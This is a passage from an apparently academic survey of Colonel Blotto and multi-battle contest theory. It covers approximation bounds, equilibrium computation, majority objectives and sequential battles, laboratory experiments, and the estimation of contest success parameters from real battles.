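Vu and colleagues begin with the classic game. They prove that neither player can gain more than εW by abandoning the independently uniform strategy if

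n ≥ C·max(1, ln(1/ε))/ε²,

where W is the larger of the two players' total values when they disagree. The error ε therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and halving it takes about four times as many battlefields.

Vu and colleagues do not calculate the constant C, which depends on the budgets and on how much the values vary, so the theorem gives no number of battlefields at which the strategy becomes safe. The theorem also requires the values to stay between fixed limits as n grows, which excludes a game where one battlefield always holds half the total value. Adding small battlefields to such a game would never average out the draw for the large one.

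### The error from near-ties

A lottery game adds a second source of error. Let δ be an upper limit on the chance of a near-tie, meaning that one player's random draw for a battlefield falls so close to a fixed allocation by the rival that the CSF differs from winner-take-all by at least ε. The limit must hold for every battlefield and for every amount the rival might send. Vu and colleagues prove that no player can then gain more than

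(8δ + 13ε)W.

ε both measures the rescaling error and sets the threshold for a near-tie. Reducing ε therefore requires more battlefields and makes δ larger, because smaller differences then count as noticeable.

The proof starts with the payoff from deviating, then changes one element at a time until it reaches the payoff from following the strategy. The table gives the error each change can introduce, as a share of W.

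| Change | Error |
|---|---|
| Replace the rival's rescaled amounts with the original draws | 2δ + 4ε |
| Replace the lottery with winner-take-all | δ + ε |
| Replace the deviating allocation with the player's own draws | 0 |
| Replace winner-take-all with the lottery | δ + ε |
| Restore the rival's rescaled amounts | 2δ + 3ε |
| Restore the player's own rescaled amounts | 2δ + 4ε |

The third change adds no error because the draws are optimal against each other in the classic game. Later in the paper, Vu and colleagues restate the bound as 8ε + 13δ, but their proof supports 8δ + 13ε. The slip does not affect their final theorem, which sets δ equal to ε, so the bound is 21ε either way.

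The coefficients are larger than they need to be. Vu and colleagues reduce the bound to (2δ + 5ε)W for CSFs with bounded slope, but the number of battlefields this requires depends on the slope, which in the logit form grows with R. The smaller bound holds for every CSF. More spending never lowers a player's chance of winning, so any CSF is an average of rules under which a player wins by spending more than some threshold. With enough battlefields, rescaling changes the chance of passing any threshold by at most ε, so it changes the average by at most ε too. The first row and the last two rows of the table then each add ε to the bound.

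When the players agree on the values, a player who uses the strategy can also expect to fall short of the most that any strategy could guarantee by no more than the same error, whatever the rival does.

### How large R must be

Vu and colleagues give limits on δ of order

n·(ε^(−1/R) − 1) for the power form, and n·ln(1/ε)/R for the logit form.

Both grow with n, so they require an R of order (n/ε)·ln(1/ε) or more, as well as enough battlefields, to bring the total error below ε. Taken literally, this condition means that a game with ten times as many battlefields needs an R ten times as high.

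#### The power form does not need R to grow with n

The factor n in the power-form limit comes from an overestimate. The width of the near-tie band is proportional to the rival's allocation, which Vu and colleagues replace with twice the larger budget, an amount that no allocation or draw can exceed. A typical allocation is about 1/n of the budget, so this makes the band about n times too wide.

Suppose instead that the rival sends y to a battlefield and the player draws uniformly from 0 to T. A near-tie occurs when the draw is between y/r and y·r, where r = ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/R). The part of this band inside the range is longest when y·r = T, and it then runs from T/r² to T. The chance of a near-tie is therefore at most

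δ = 1 − (ε/(1 − ε))^(2/R),

which is never more than (2/R)·ln((1 − ε)/ε). Neither n nor the budgets appear in it. A player who sometimes draws zero has an even lower chance of a near-tie, because under the power form zero loses to any positive amount, just as it does under winner-take-all. A fixed bias moves the band without changing the limit.

The table shows this limit when a difference of 5 percentage points counts as noticeable.

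| R | Largest ratio that is a near-tie | Limit on δ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 1.003 | 0.006 |

An R of order (1/ε)·ln(1/ε) is therefore enough, however many battlefields there are. But R must still be very high, about 2,200, to bring 8δ + 13ε down to 0.1 with δ = ε.

#### The logit form

In the logit form, the band has a fixed width in units, while the range of the draws shrinks if players spread the same budget over more battlefields. With equal values, the chance of a near-tie against uniform draws is at most

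n·ln((1 − ε)/ε)/(R·X_A).

This limit depends on R times the average allocation, X_A/n. If A averages 60 units per battlefield and R = 1, the limit is 0.05 at the 5% level. If n grows while the budgets stay the same, R must grow in proportion to n to keep the limit at 0.05. If the budgets grow in proportion to n, R can stay at 1.

This part of the published proof has a gap when the budgets differ, because it omits the chance that the poorer player draws zero. If A has 60 units and B has 40, B sends nothing to a given battlefield a third of the time. If A sends a tiny amount there, A has about an even chance under the logit form but is certain to win under winner-take-all. By definition, δ is therefore at least 1/3 however large R is, so a bound that includes 8δ is useless.

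The conclusion still holds, but it needs a different argument. If A deliberately sends tiny amounts, A gains nothing from these near-ties, because A gets a coin toss where winner-take-all would give A a win. If A follows the strategy, A's draws are uniform and rarely that small. The error bound therefore holds if δ excludes near-ties with a rival who sends nothing.

### Computing the classic game

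The rescaling error disappears if the players can use an exact equilibrium of the classic game, but for a long time researchers could construct one only in special cases. Vu and colleagues use distributions from the General Lotto game, where players have to stay within their budgets only on average. Kovenock and Roberson explain when these distributions stop working in the Blotto game. With n equally valued battlefields, the poorer player, B, contests n·X_B/X_A of them on average. If that number is below two, no strategy that stays within the budget in every draw has these distributions, and B expects to win less than in the General Lotto game. With ten battlefields, this happens when B has less than a fifth of A's budget.

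Vu and colleagues keep the budgets fixed as n grows, so the games in their theorem eventually fall outside this region. They suspect that the error of their strategy may be large for games inside it.

Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, give an exact method for games in which the players agree on the values and no battlefield's share of the total value exceeds half of X_B/X_A. The largest battlefield can therefore hold up to half the value when budgets are equal, and up to a third when they are 60 and 40 units. The method groups the battlefields until at most four random amounts remain, chooses those amounts so that they add up to the budget, and then divides each group's amount among its battlefields. Drawing an allocation takes a number of steps proportional to n.

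For all other budgets and agreed values, Bichler and Ghosh give an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium with any chosen error. Unlike the independently uniform strategy, it does not need a large number of battlefields. The number of steps is roughly

n + m²/ε⁵,

where m is the smaller of n and 1/ε, leaving out constants and logarithms. With many battlefields, that is about ten million steps for an error of 10% of the total value but about 100 trillion for an error of 1%. The algorithm solves the problem in principle, but high accuracy is still expensive.

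#### Why a fine grid can fail

A simpler approach would be to solve the game on a grid of small units, as Mazur does for the logit form. This approximation is reliable there at a given R, because moving a fraction of a unit changes a player's chance of winning by at most R/4 times that fraction. The grid must become finer as R grows, and under winner-take-all no grid is fine enough to guarantee a good approximation.

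Bichler and Ghosh prove this with two equally valued battlefields and budgets of 1 and 2/3. On every grid in their example, the finite game has an exact equilibrium in which B expects a third of the total value. If B moves half a grid step from one battlefield to the other, it still wins the first whenever it would have won before, and it turns a tie in the second into a win. This raises B's expected share to 5/12, a gain of 1/12 of the total value however fine the grid is. On the grid, B would have to move a whole step and would lose as much as it gained.

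Their own algorithm avoids this problem by checking, for each amount that a player might send, whether a rival has enough resources left to exceed it by any margin, however small.

### Moderate values of R

At moderate R, Vu and colleagues' error bound exceeds the whole value of the game, so it is uninformative. Direct calculation shows that strategies from the classic game can still do well.

Suppose the players agree on the values, b = 1, and A uses an exact equilibrium strategy of the classic game in a power-form game. If B sends y to a battlefield where A's amount is uniform from 0 to T, B wins it with probability

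(y/T)·∫ du/(1 + u^R),

where the integral runs from 0 to T/y. This chance rises at a diminishing rate at every R, even when R is above 1, because A's randomisation smooths out the contest. B's best response is therefore to divide the budget in proportion to the values. With equal budgets, y is half of T, and at R = 2 the formula gives ½·arctan(2), or 0.554. B would win half the total value by following the classic strategy, so deviating gains 5.4% of it.

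The same reasoning applies to A, who also wins every battlefield that B leaves empty. The table gives the most each player could gain by deviating, as a percentage of the total value.

| R | Either player, equal budgets | Richer player, 60 v 40 | Poorer player, 60 v 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
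| 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

These figures apply to any number of battlefields, as long as none is too valuable for Bichler and Ghosh's exact method. The possible gain is already negligible at R = 20, although the general theorem guarantees an error of 10% only when R is in the thousands.

Because the game is constant-sum, the table also bounds the players' expected payoffs in equilibrium. With 60 units against 40 and R = 3, A's strategy holds B to at most 38.5% of the total value and B's strategy guarantees B at least 30.3%, so B's expected share in any equilibrium must lie between those figures.

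Under the logit form, with equal budgets and equally valued battlefields, a player can gain at most about 1.9% by deviating from the classic strategy, whatever R is. The gain is largest when R times the average allocation is about 4, and the best deviation is then to leave about a third of the battlefields empty. The gain can be larger when battlefield values are unequal. With values of 5, 3 and 2, budgets of 40 each and R = 0.05, a player gains 4.6% by sending everything to the first battlefield.

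A small possible gain from switching strategies is weak evidence of how players will actually behave. In a raffle with equal budgets, the classic strategy comes within 4.9% of a best response, yet the only equilibrium is the proportional split, which involves no randomising. When R is too high for that split to be an equilibrium, players can calculate roughly what they should expect to win, but Vu and colleagues' theorem does not identify the allocations an exact equilibrium would use or their probabilities.

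## Winning a majority and fighting in sequence

In the Blotto games so far, each battlefield a player won added its value to that player's total. Under a majority objective, a player gets the whole prize for winning more than half of the battlefields, or more than half of their total value, and nothing otherwise. Kovenock and Roberson give the example of a US presidential candidate, who needs to win states that together hold a majority of the electoral votes.

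Take three battlefields of equal value, and let A win each with probability p, independently of the others. A wins all three with probability p³ and exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p), so A's chance of a majority is

3p² − 2p³.

At p = 0.6, this is 0.648.

Independence matters here, though it did not when players added up values. If the same player always wins all three battlefields, A's chance of a majority is 0.6. Under other kinds of dependence it can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, although A expects to win 1.8 battlefields in every case. It is 0.9 if A wins exactly two battlefields 90% of the time and none otherwise, and 0.4 if A wins all three 40% of the time and only one otherwise. The models below assume independence, which is doubtful for election districts.

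The threshold for winning need not be a majority. Kovenock and Roberson describe a contest in which a defender must hold every target and an attacker needs to take only one. If a raffle decides each of three targets and the defender has 60 units to the attacker's 40, both still divide their units evenly. The defender then holds each target with probability 0.6, but holds all three with probability only 0.216.

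### Pivotal battlefields

A battlefield is pivotal when the other results leave the majority open, so that whoever wins it wins the prize. In the power form, one more unit of A's spending on battlefield i raises A's chance of a majority by

(chance that i is pivotal) · R·p_i(1 − p_i)/x_i.

A battlefield's chance of being pivotal replaces its value w_i. With three equal battlefields, each is pivotal when the players split the other two, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), or 0.48 at p = 0.6.

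Snyder (1989), in *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources*, compares parties that maximise their expected number of seats with parties that maximise their chance of a majority, and finds that the two goals may lead to qualitatively different behaviour. For example, suppose two parties, A and B, have equal budgets and contest three districts under the raffle with bias. A has a bias of 4 in the first district, B has the same advantage in the second, and neither has an advantage in the third. Parties that maximise expected seats spend 28% of their budgets in each of the first two districts and 44% in the third. Parties that maximise their chance of a majority spend 24%, 24% and 52%, because the third district is pivotal with probability 0.68 and each of the others with probability 0.5.

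*Optimal Campaigning in Presidential Elections* similarly recommends that candidates under the Electoral College favour states that are likely to be decisive and also have very close races. The strategies it estimates from opinion polls in September of the election year closely resemble those of actual campaigns.

### The Banzhaf index

An earlier paper, *The 3/2's Rule in Presidential Campaigning* (Brams and Davis, 1974), found that candidates should spend in each state roughly in proportion to its electoral votes raised to the power 3/2. A state with four times as many electoral votes as another would then get eight times as much money.

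Lake (1979), in *A New Campaign Resource Allocation Model*, assumed that candidates maximise their chance of winning the election and derived a different rule. Under this rule, candidates with equal budgets should spend on each battlefield in proportion to its Banzhaf power index. A battlefield is pivotal in a winning combination if the combination would lose its majority without it. The battlefield's index is the number of combinations in which it is pivotal, divided by the sum of these counts over all battlefields. Lake, too, concluded that large states attract a disproportionate share of the money.

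The index can differ greatly from a battlefield's share of the total value. If three battlefields are worth 4, 3 and 2, any two make a majority, so each has an index of 1/3. With 60 units, A sends 20 to each. A player maximising total value would instead send 26.7, 20 and 13.3.

Duffy and Matros extend the analysis to unequal budgets, with an unbiased raffle in each battlefield and values that rule out an exact tie. They prove that there is at most one pure equilibrium, in which both players divide their budgets in the same proportions. These proportions are the Banzhaf indices when there are up to four battlefields, but can depend on the budgets when there are five or more.

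One example has five battlefields worth 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. A majority requires either the large battlefield and at least one small one, or all four small ones. The large battlefield is pivotal in 14 of the 16 winning combinations and each small one in 2, so their indices are 7/11 and 1/11. The table shows how both players divide their budgets.

| | Battlefield worth 3 | Each battlefield worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
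| Majority objective, equal budgets | 63.6% | 9.1% |
| Majority objective, budgets of 60 and 40 | 62.9% | 9.3% |
| Majority objective, budgets of 4 to 1 | 57.5% | 10.6% |
| Sum of values, any budgets | 42.9% | 14.3% |

The Banzhaf index gives every combination the same weight, which is right only if each battlefield is a coin toss. In six of the large battlefield's 14 pivotal positions, each player wins two small battlefields. Such splits become relatively rare when one player has a much larger budget, so the large battlefield becomes somewhat less important. The change is slight when the budgets are 60 and 40, and the index remains a good approximation unless the budgets are very unequal.

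#### When an equilibrium exists

Duffy and Matros guarantee an equilibrium with three battlefields only if neither budget is more than three times the other, and with four only if the budget ratio is between 9/11 and 11/9. These limits are stricter than necessary because the test behind them considers every small change in a player's allocation, including changes that violate the budget constraint. When the test considers only changes that move units between battlefields, the proportional allocation passes at any budget ratio.

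A simple argument proves that the even split is an equilibrium for three equally powerful battlefields. Suppose B sends 10 units to each battlefield and A divides 20 units between two of them. If A sends 15 and 5, A wins both with probability 0.20 and loses both with probability 0.27. If A sends 10 and 10, both probabilities are 0.25. Evening out the amounts makes two wins more likely and two losses less likely, so it cannot lower A's chance of a majority. The argument works for any budgets, any R up to 1 and any odd number of equally valued battlefields.

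### Battles fought one after another

Many contests for a majority consist of battles fought in sequence. In a tennis match or a series of primary elections, the players know the results of earlier battles when they decide how much to spend on the next one, and the contest may end before the last battle.

Klumpp and Konrad (2018) study this problem with fixed budgets in *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games*. There are N battles, where N is odd, and the first player to win more than half of them wins the prize. Before each battle, both players see the results so far and how much of the budget the other has left. Klumpp and Konrad prove that in every equilibrium each player spends 1/N of the original budget in each battle that takes place. Solomon independently showed that such an equilibrium exists, and the three published a joint paper in 2019.

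If A has 60 units, B has 40 and there are three battles, A spends 20 in each and B spends 13.3. In a raffle, A wins each battle with probability 0.6, regardless of earlier results. Winning the first battle raises A's chance of the prize from 0.648 to 0.84, and losing it lowers that chance to 0.36, but neither result changes what the players spend next.

The players have no reason to allocate more to one battle than another, because each is pivotal with probability 2p(1 − p). The third battle decides the contest if it takes place, but it takes place only if the players split the first two. The first two battles always take place, but each decides the contest only if the players would split the other two.

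#### Which contest success functions work

The proof uses the averaging argument from the simultaneous game and requires the CSF to meet two conditions. A player's returns must diminish, and each extra unit must reduce the player's chance of losing the battle by a smaller percentage than the unit before. The second condition ensures that evening out the amounts makes two losses less likely. Both conditions hold for the power form with R at most 1, with or without a bias, and for the raffle with head starts.

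The logit form fails the second condition at every R, because an extra unit reduces A's chance of losing by about R·p in percentage terms, and p rises with A's spending. If R = 0.05, B spends 10 in each of two battles, and A spends 15 and 5, then A has a 0.246 chance of winning both and the same chance of losing both. If A spends 10 and 10 instead, both chances rise to 0.25, so evening out is no longer clearly an improvement. With equal budgets and three battles, a player can beat an even split by taking a few units from one battle and sharing them between the other two, as in the logit game for total value.

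#### More battles

Spreading the same budgets over more battles usually helps the stronger side. Under the power form, A's chance of winning each battle depends only on the ratio of the budgets, so it stays at 0.6 however many battles there are. A's chance of winning a majority rises from 0.648 with three battles to 0.75 with 11 and 0.83 with 21, and approaches 1 as the number of battles grows.

Head starts can reverse this effect. In one of Klumpp and Konrad's examples, a raffle decides each battle, both players have a head start of 1 in every battle, and A has a budget of 20 against the opponent's 5. A's chance of winning the contest peaks at 0.867 with 11 battles, then falls towards 1/2 as the number of battles grows. It falls because the budgets are spread more thinly, so the equal head starts make up most of the effective effort in each battle.

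### Why a fixed budget removes momentum

When players pay for their effort, an early win gives the winner an advantage in later battles. Klumpp and Polborn (2005), in *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect*, use this result to explain why candidates campaign so heavily in the first states to vote. In their main example, a raffle decides each of three districts and the nomination goes to the first candidate to win two. For a nomination worth 100 to each candidate, the calculation runs backwards from the last district:

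1. If the candidates are tied after two districts, the third is a single raffle for the nomination, in which each spends 25 and expects to gain 25.
2. In the second district, the leader gets 100 by winning and 25 by losing, a difference of 75. The trailing candidate gets 25 by winning and nothing by losing, a difference of 25. The leader therefore spends three times as much, 14.1 against 4.7, and wins with probability 0.75.
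3. In the first district, both candidates spend 16.4, because winning there brings this advantage.

The winner of the first district gets the nomination with probability 0.875. If the candidates instead matched each other's spending in every remaining district, the probability would be 0.75.

With fixed budgets, the trailing player cannot save anything by giving up. Suppose A and B have equal budgets and A has won the first of three battles. If A wins the second, A wins the prize. If B wins it, each player has a 1/2 chance of the prize. Both players therefore have the same amount at stake in the second battle. With costly effort, the stakes were 75 and 25, because the trailing player expected to spend a lot to turn a tie into a win.

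Klumpp and Konrad attribute the even split to fixed budgets combined with the majority objective. They contrast it with a model by Sela and Erez in which players also have fixed budgets but maximise the number of battles they win, and in which they spend more in early battles. The difference in objectives cannot fully explain this contrast, because an even split is also an equilibrium for players who maximise wins if unspent resources are worthless, the battles are equally valued and the power form with R up to 1 decides each battle.

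Momentum also reduces total spending. In Klumpp and Polborn's model, candidates spend 64 on average when the three districts vote in sequence and 75 when they vote on the same day. With seven or more districts voting on the same day, average total spending equals the full value of the nomination, but when many districts vote in sequence, it equals only about 63% of that value. A cap on campaign budgets would weaken the advantage of an early win, but candidates who see no value in unspent money would have no reason to save it once they fell behind.

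### Tug of war

In a tug of war, the winner is the first player to lead by L battles. The contest could continue indefinitely, so players cannot divide a fixed budget evenly among all the battles. Under the power form, Klumpp (2021), in *Colonel Blotto's Tug of War*, finds an equilibrium in which both players spend the same fraction of what they have left. The ratio of their remaining budgets stays constant, and so does A's chance of winning a battle, so this game has no momentum either.

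If the budgets are equal and A leads by d battles, the fraction is

1/((L + d)(L − d)).

The denominator is the number of battles the players should expect before the contest ends. If L = 2, for example, they spend a quarter of their remaining units when they are tied and a third when one of them is ahead.

When budgets are unequal, the players instead base their spending on how long the contest would be expected to last if the lead were reversed. They spend most heavily when the poorer player is close to winning. With L = 6, R = 0.5 and one budget five times the other, both players commit more than 38% of their remaining units when the poorer one is one battle from winning.

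Klumpp's formula for A's overall chance becomes simple at the start of the contest, when neither player leads. A's odds of winning the tug of war are then

(X_A/X_B)^(R·L).

The whole contest therefore follows the power form in the starting budgets, with exponent R·L. If R = 0.5 and A starts with 60 units against an opponent's 40, A wins each battle with probability 0.55. A wins the whole contest with probability 0.60 if L = 2 and 0.77 if L = 6.

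This equilibrium holds for all budgets only if R is at most 1/2. Klumpp derived the fractions from first-order conditions and checked by computer that they were best responses. At higher values of R, the check fails when the poorer player is one battle from winning, because that player may do better by staking everything on the next battle or by spending nothing on it. If the budgets are similar, the equilibrium can hold at values of R closer to 1.

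### Unequal players and the choice of a prize rule

A contest organiser may be able to choose how many battles a player must win. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies this choice in a model with n simultaneous battles and costly effort instead of fixed budgets. The unbiased power form with R up to 1 decides each battle, and one player has a lower cost per unit of effort than the other. The organiser divides a prize according to the number of battles each player wins. The division rule must treat the players alike, pay out the whole prize and never penalise a player for winning another battle.

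Fan and colleagues prove that if

R ≤ 2/(n + 1),

the game has exactly one equilibrium, which is pure, under every such rule and for any difference in costs. Each player makes the same effort in every battle, and their efforts are inversely proportional to their costs. With three battles, R = 0.5, a prize of 100 for the majority winner and unit costs of 1 and 1.5, the stronger player makes 6.1 units of effort per battle and the weaker player 4.1. The stronger player wins each battle with probability 0.55 and the prize with probability 0.58.

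The bound becomes strict as n grows. The table compares it with Klumpp and Polborn's value for the largest R that allows a pure equilibrium under majority rule when the players have equal costs.

| Number of battles | Equal costs, majority rule | Any costs, any prize rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| 21 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 51 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

When n is odd, a comparison with a single contest explains the bound. A very weak player who needs (n + 1)/2 wins has a chance of a majority roughly proportional to the chance of winning one battle, raised to the power (n + 1)/2, so for this player the whole contest resembles a single power-form contest with exponent R(n + 1)/2. In a single contest, such a player can make a steady effort without losing money only if the exponent is at most 1, which here means R is at most 2/(n + 1). Fan and colleagues confirm that under majority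 rule, no pure equilibrium exists at any higher R if the players are unequal enough. Fixed budgets avoid this problem because players cannot save money by staying out.

#### The rule that maximises effort

When R is within the bound, the organiser gets the most total effort from a majority rule with a tie margin. Under this rule, a player who wins at least T battles takes the whole prize, and if neither player does, they split it equally. The margin makes it harder for the stronger player to win outright and gives the weaker player a realistic chance of half the prize. If the players have equal costs and n is odd, the ordinary majority rule is best.

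The best T rises slowly with the inequality between the players. With seven battles, the ordinary majority of four remains best until the stronger player wins each battle with probability 0.689. Because R can be at most 0.25 here, reaching that probability requires the weaker player's costs to be at least 24 times the stronger player's. With three battles, the corresponding figure is at least 14 times. So within the range the theorem covers, the ordinary majority is optimal for most plausible pairs of rivals.

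Fan and colleagues also suggest that the ordinary majority rule saves resources in political campaigns, where spending is a social cost. Their theorem supports this only when the candidates are very unequal. When equal candidates contest an odd number of districts, the ordinary majority rule produces the most spending of any rule they consider.

*Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) extends the analysis of majority rule to every R up to 1 and proves that the equilibrium is always unique. When R is low enough, the equilibrium is pure for all costs. In an intermediate range of R, it is pure if the costs are similar enough and otherwise semi-pure, meaning that only one player randomises. When R is higher still, both players randomise over infinitely many positive levels of effort. This last type of equilibrium occurs only with seven or more battlefields.

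## Experiments and the measurement of R

Economists have tested several of these equilibria in the laboratory, where the experimenter chooses the contest success function and can record exactly what each player spends. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to estimate R and b from the results of contests, often without a good measure of spending.

### Overspending on a single prize

In 1989, Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory raffle of this kind. Pairs of players competed for $8, and on average they spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount of $2 each. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviews 30 experiments with raffles between equal players. In 28 of them, players spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, by between 10% and 256%. The median excess is 72%. With two players and a prize of 100, that means each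 player spends 43 instead of 25 and expects to gain only 7 instead of 25. In several experiments, players lost money on average.

Mistakes probably explain part of the excess. A player who picked an amount at random between zero and the value of the prize would spend half the prize on average, which is twice the equilibrium amount in a raffle with two players and about five times that amount with nine. Sheremeta cites an experiment in which the excess also grew with the number of players, from 30% with two to 61% with four and 230% with nine.

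How much players spend also depends on their endowment, which is the most they can spend. In one of Sheremeta's own experiments, four players competed for a prize of 120, so equilibrium spending was 22.5 per player. Players spent 29.3 on average when they had 60 to spend, and 21.0 when they had 40. Choosing at random would have produced averages of 30 and 20. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reexamine the same 30 experiments and report that overspending first rises and then falls as endowments grow relative to the prize.

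Some players also seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. When Sheremeta offered a prize worth nothing, more than 40% of players still paid to compete for it. Those who spent more on the worthless prize tended to spend more on the real one, although the correlation was only 0.31.

### Dividing a fixed budget

In a Blotto game, players must use their whole budgets, so they cannot overspend and can only make mistakes in how they divide the budget. In a constant-sum game, one player's mistake is also the other's gain, whereas overspending in a single contest reduces the players' combined earnings.

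Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, gave player A 200 tokens and player B 120 tokens to divide among eight equally valuable battlefields. The 128 students kept the same role throughout. They played 15 rounds in which a raffle decided each battlefield and 15 under the winner-take-all rule. Half the sessions began with the raffle.

In the raffle, A sends 25 tokens to every battlefield in equilibrium and B sends 15. In equilibrium under the winner-take-all rule, A's amount on each battlefield is uniformly distributed between 0 and 50, while B sends nothing to a given battlefield with probability 0.4 and otherwise draws from the same distribution. Because players must use every token, A averages 25 tokens per battlefield and B averages 15 under either rule. The table therefore compares how much the amounts vary, measured by their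 standard deviation.

| | Predicted variation | Observed variation | Predicted share of battlefields won | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, raffle | 0 | 7.5 | 0.625 | 0.64 |
| B, raffle | 0 | 9.3 | 0.375 | 0.36 |
| A, winner-take-all | 14.4 | 11.4 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| B, winner-take-all | 16.6 | 15.0 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Players varied their allocations more under the winner-take-all rule, as the theory predicts, and B often left battlefields empty. Only 0.5% of allocations exceeded 50 tokens. In the raffle, however, most allocations differed from the equilibrium amounts, which were 25 tokens for A and 15 for B. A sent exactly the equilibrium amount 45% of the time in the first five rounds and 43% in the last five, while B did so 34% and then 37% of the time. The variation shrank with practice. A also sent about 103 tokens to the first four battlefields on the screen and 97 to the last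 four, although all eight were worth the same.

Chowdhury and colleagues count the observed shares as support for the theory, but shares are a weak test of it because moderate errors barely change them. In the raffle, errors as large as those in the table would lower B's expected share only from 0.375 to about 0.35. Under the winner-take-all rule, if A plays the equilibrium strategy, B's expected share is 0.30 for any allocation that puts no more than 50 tokens on any one battlefield.

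A player who randomises should also be unpredictable from one round to the next, at least against an opponent who can learn the player's habits. Under the winner-take-all rule, A repeated the previous round's allocation to a battlefield 52% of the time when opponents were drawn at random each round, and 18% of the time when the opponent stayed the same. For B, the figures were 36% and 24%. Players with changing opponents also tended to send more tokens to battlefields they had just won, but players with a fixed opponent did not.

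### Total value or a majority

In 2017, Duffy and Matros tested whether players allocate differently when they need a majority. They gave each of 144 students 120 tokens to divide among four battlefields, each decided by a raffle. In 20 rounds, players earned the value of every battlefield they won. In another 20, whoever won more than half the total value received all 100 points. The battlefields were worth 35, 30, 25 and 10 for half the students, and 45, 25, 20 and 10 for the other half.

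With the first set of values, any two of the three larger battlefields make a majority, so the smallest is never pivotal. With the second set, the largest battlefield and any other make a majority, and so do the three smaller ones together. The smallest battlefield is then as important as the ones worth 25 and 20.

| Values | Objective | Equilibrium allocation | Average allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
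| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Total value | 42, 36, 30, 12 | 44.6, 39.7, 27.7, 8.0 |
| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Majority | 40, 40, 40, 0 | 34.7, 45.1, 35.9, 4.3 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Total value | 54, 30, 24, 12 | 60.1, 31.8, 19.1, 9.0 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Majority | 60, 20, 20, 20 | 58.9, 22.7, 19.4, 18.9 |

The clearest evidence that players understood the majority objective is that they sent an average of 4.3 tokens to the battlefield worth 10 when it could not affect the majority and 18.9 when it could.

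Individual allocations were much further from equilibrium than the averages were. Players chose the exact equilibrium amount between 1% and 43% of the time, depending on the battlefield and the objective. They made larger errors under the majority objective, probably because working out how often a battlefield is pivotal is harder than dividing tokens in proportion to value. Players who made large errors under one objective also tended to make them under the other.

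When the goal was to maximise total value, players spent too much on the two most valuable battlefields and too little on the other two. Enjoyment of winning does not easily explain this. If every win brought the same extra pleasure, the battlefields would be closer in value to players, who would then spread their tokens more evenly.

Duffy and Matros also report that the equilibrium allocation was a best response to the average allocation in all four cases. For total value, equal budgets nearly guarantee this, because in a nearly even contest a small change in the rival's spending hardly affects the return on one's own. The best response to 60.1, 31.8, 19.1, 9.0 is 54.2, 30.1, 23.8, 11.8, almost exactly the equilibrium.

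Players also had little reason to correct their errors. The average allocation in the third row earns 49.7 points instead of 50 against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. The difference was worth about six cents, and players lost it only if the experimenters picked that round for payment.

### Estimating R and b

In the power form, A's log odds are ln b + R·ln(x/y), so plotting them against ln(x/y) gives a straight line with slope R and height ln b at equal spending. In the logit form, plotting them against x − y gives a straight line, also with slope R.

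Researchers can observe who won a single contest but not the odds. They can group contests with similar spending and estimate the odds from the share that A won, or use logistic regression to find the values of R and b that make the observed wins and losses most likely.

Suppose A wins 50 of 100 contests at equal spending and 69 of 100 when it spends 60 against 40. The first result gives b = 1. The second gives odds of 69 to 31, so R is ln(69/31)/ln(1.5), or 1.97. The contests at 60 against 40 could not determine R on their own, because b = 1.48 and R = 1 fit them equally well. Even with all 200 contests, the 95% confidence interval for R runs from 0.55 to 3.40. That range includes values at which a Blotto game has a simple pure equilibrium and values at which it may have none.

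Estimating R from how much players spend requires assuming that they follow the equilibrium. In a single contest between equal players, equilibrium spending is proportional to R as long as a pure equilibrium exists. But in the median experiment in Sheremeta's review, players spent 72% more than predicted, so this method would estimate R at 1.72 when it was actually 1. In a Blotto game where R is the same on every battlefield and players agree on the battlefields' values, the equilibrium allocation is the same for any R up to 1, so allocations are even less informative about R.

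### Why real contests are difficult to use

The main obstacle is measuring effort. Jia and Skaperdas (2011) point out in *Technologies of Conflict* that an army's strength depends partly on morale, intelligence and logistics, which are hard to measure. Researchers therefore use substitutes such as troop numbers or casualties. Random errors in these measures make effort seem less decisive than it is. If half the variation in the measured ln(x/y) is error, the estimate of R will be roughly half its true value.

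The main data set on individual battles comes from Dupuy's institute and covers major battles since 1600. Military historians who knew the results rated each side's morale and leadership, so they may have rated the winners too highly. Jia and Skaperdas consider this bias modest, citing evidence that only a few of the ratings are strongly related to the outcome.

Jia and Skaperdas report Rotte and Schmidt's 2002 estimates from these data. Better leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by 45 percentage points and better morale by 27. The ratio of the attacker's force to the defender's averaged 2.16, and an increase of 1 in this ratio raised the attacker's chance by about 5 points. Rotte and Schmidt did not estimate the power form, but R must be at least 0.45 for its curve to have that slope at the average ratio. If the attacker's chance at that ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, R would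 be at most 0.53. This estimate of R is rough, and errors in measuring the forces could make it too low.

Effort also responds to the expected result. An army that is losing badly may withdraw, and one that is winning easily may hold back its reserves. A candidate who spends most in the hardest districts will seem to gain little from spending unless the researcher accounts for the bias in each district.

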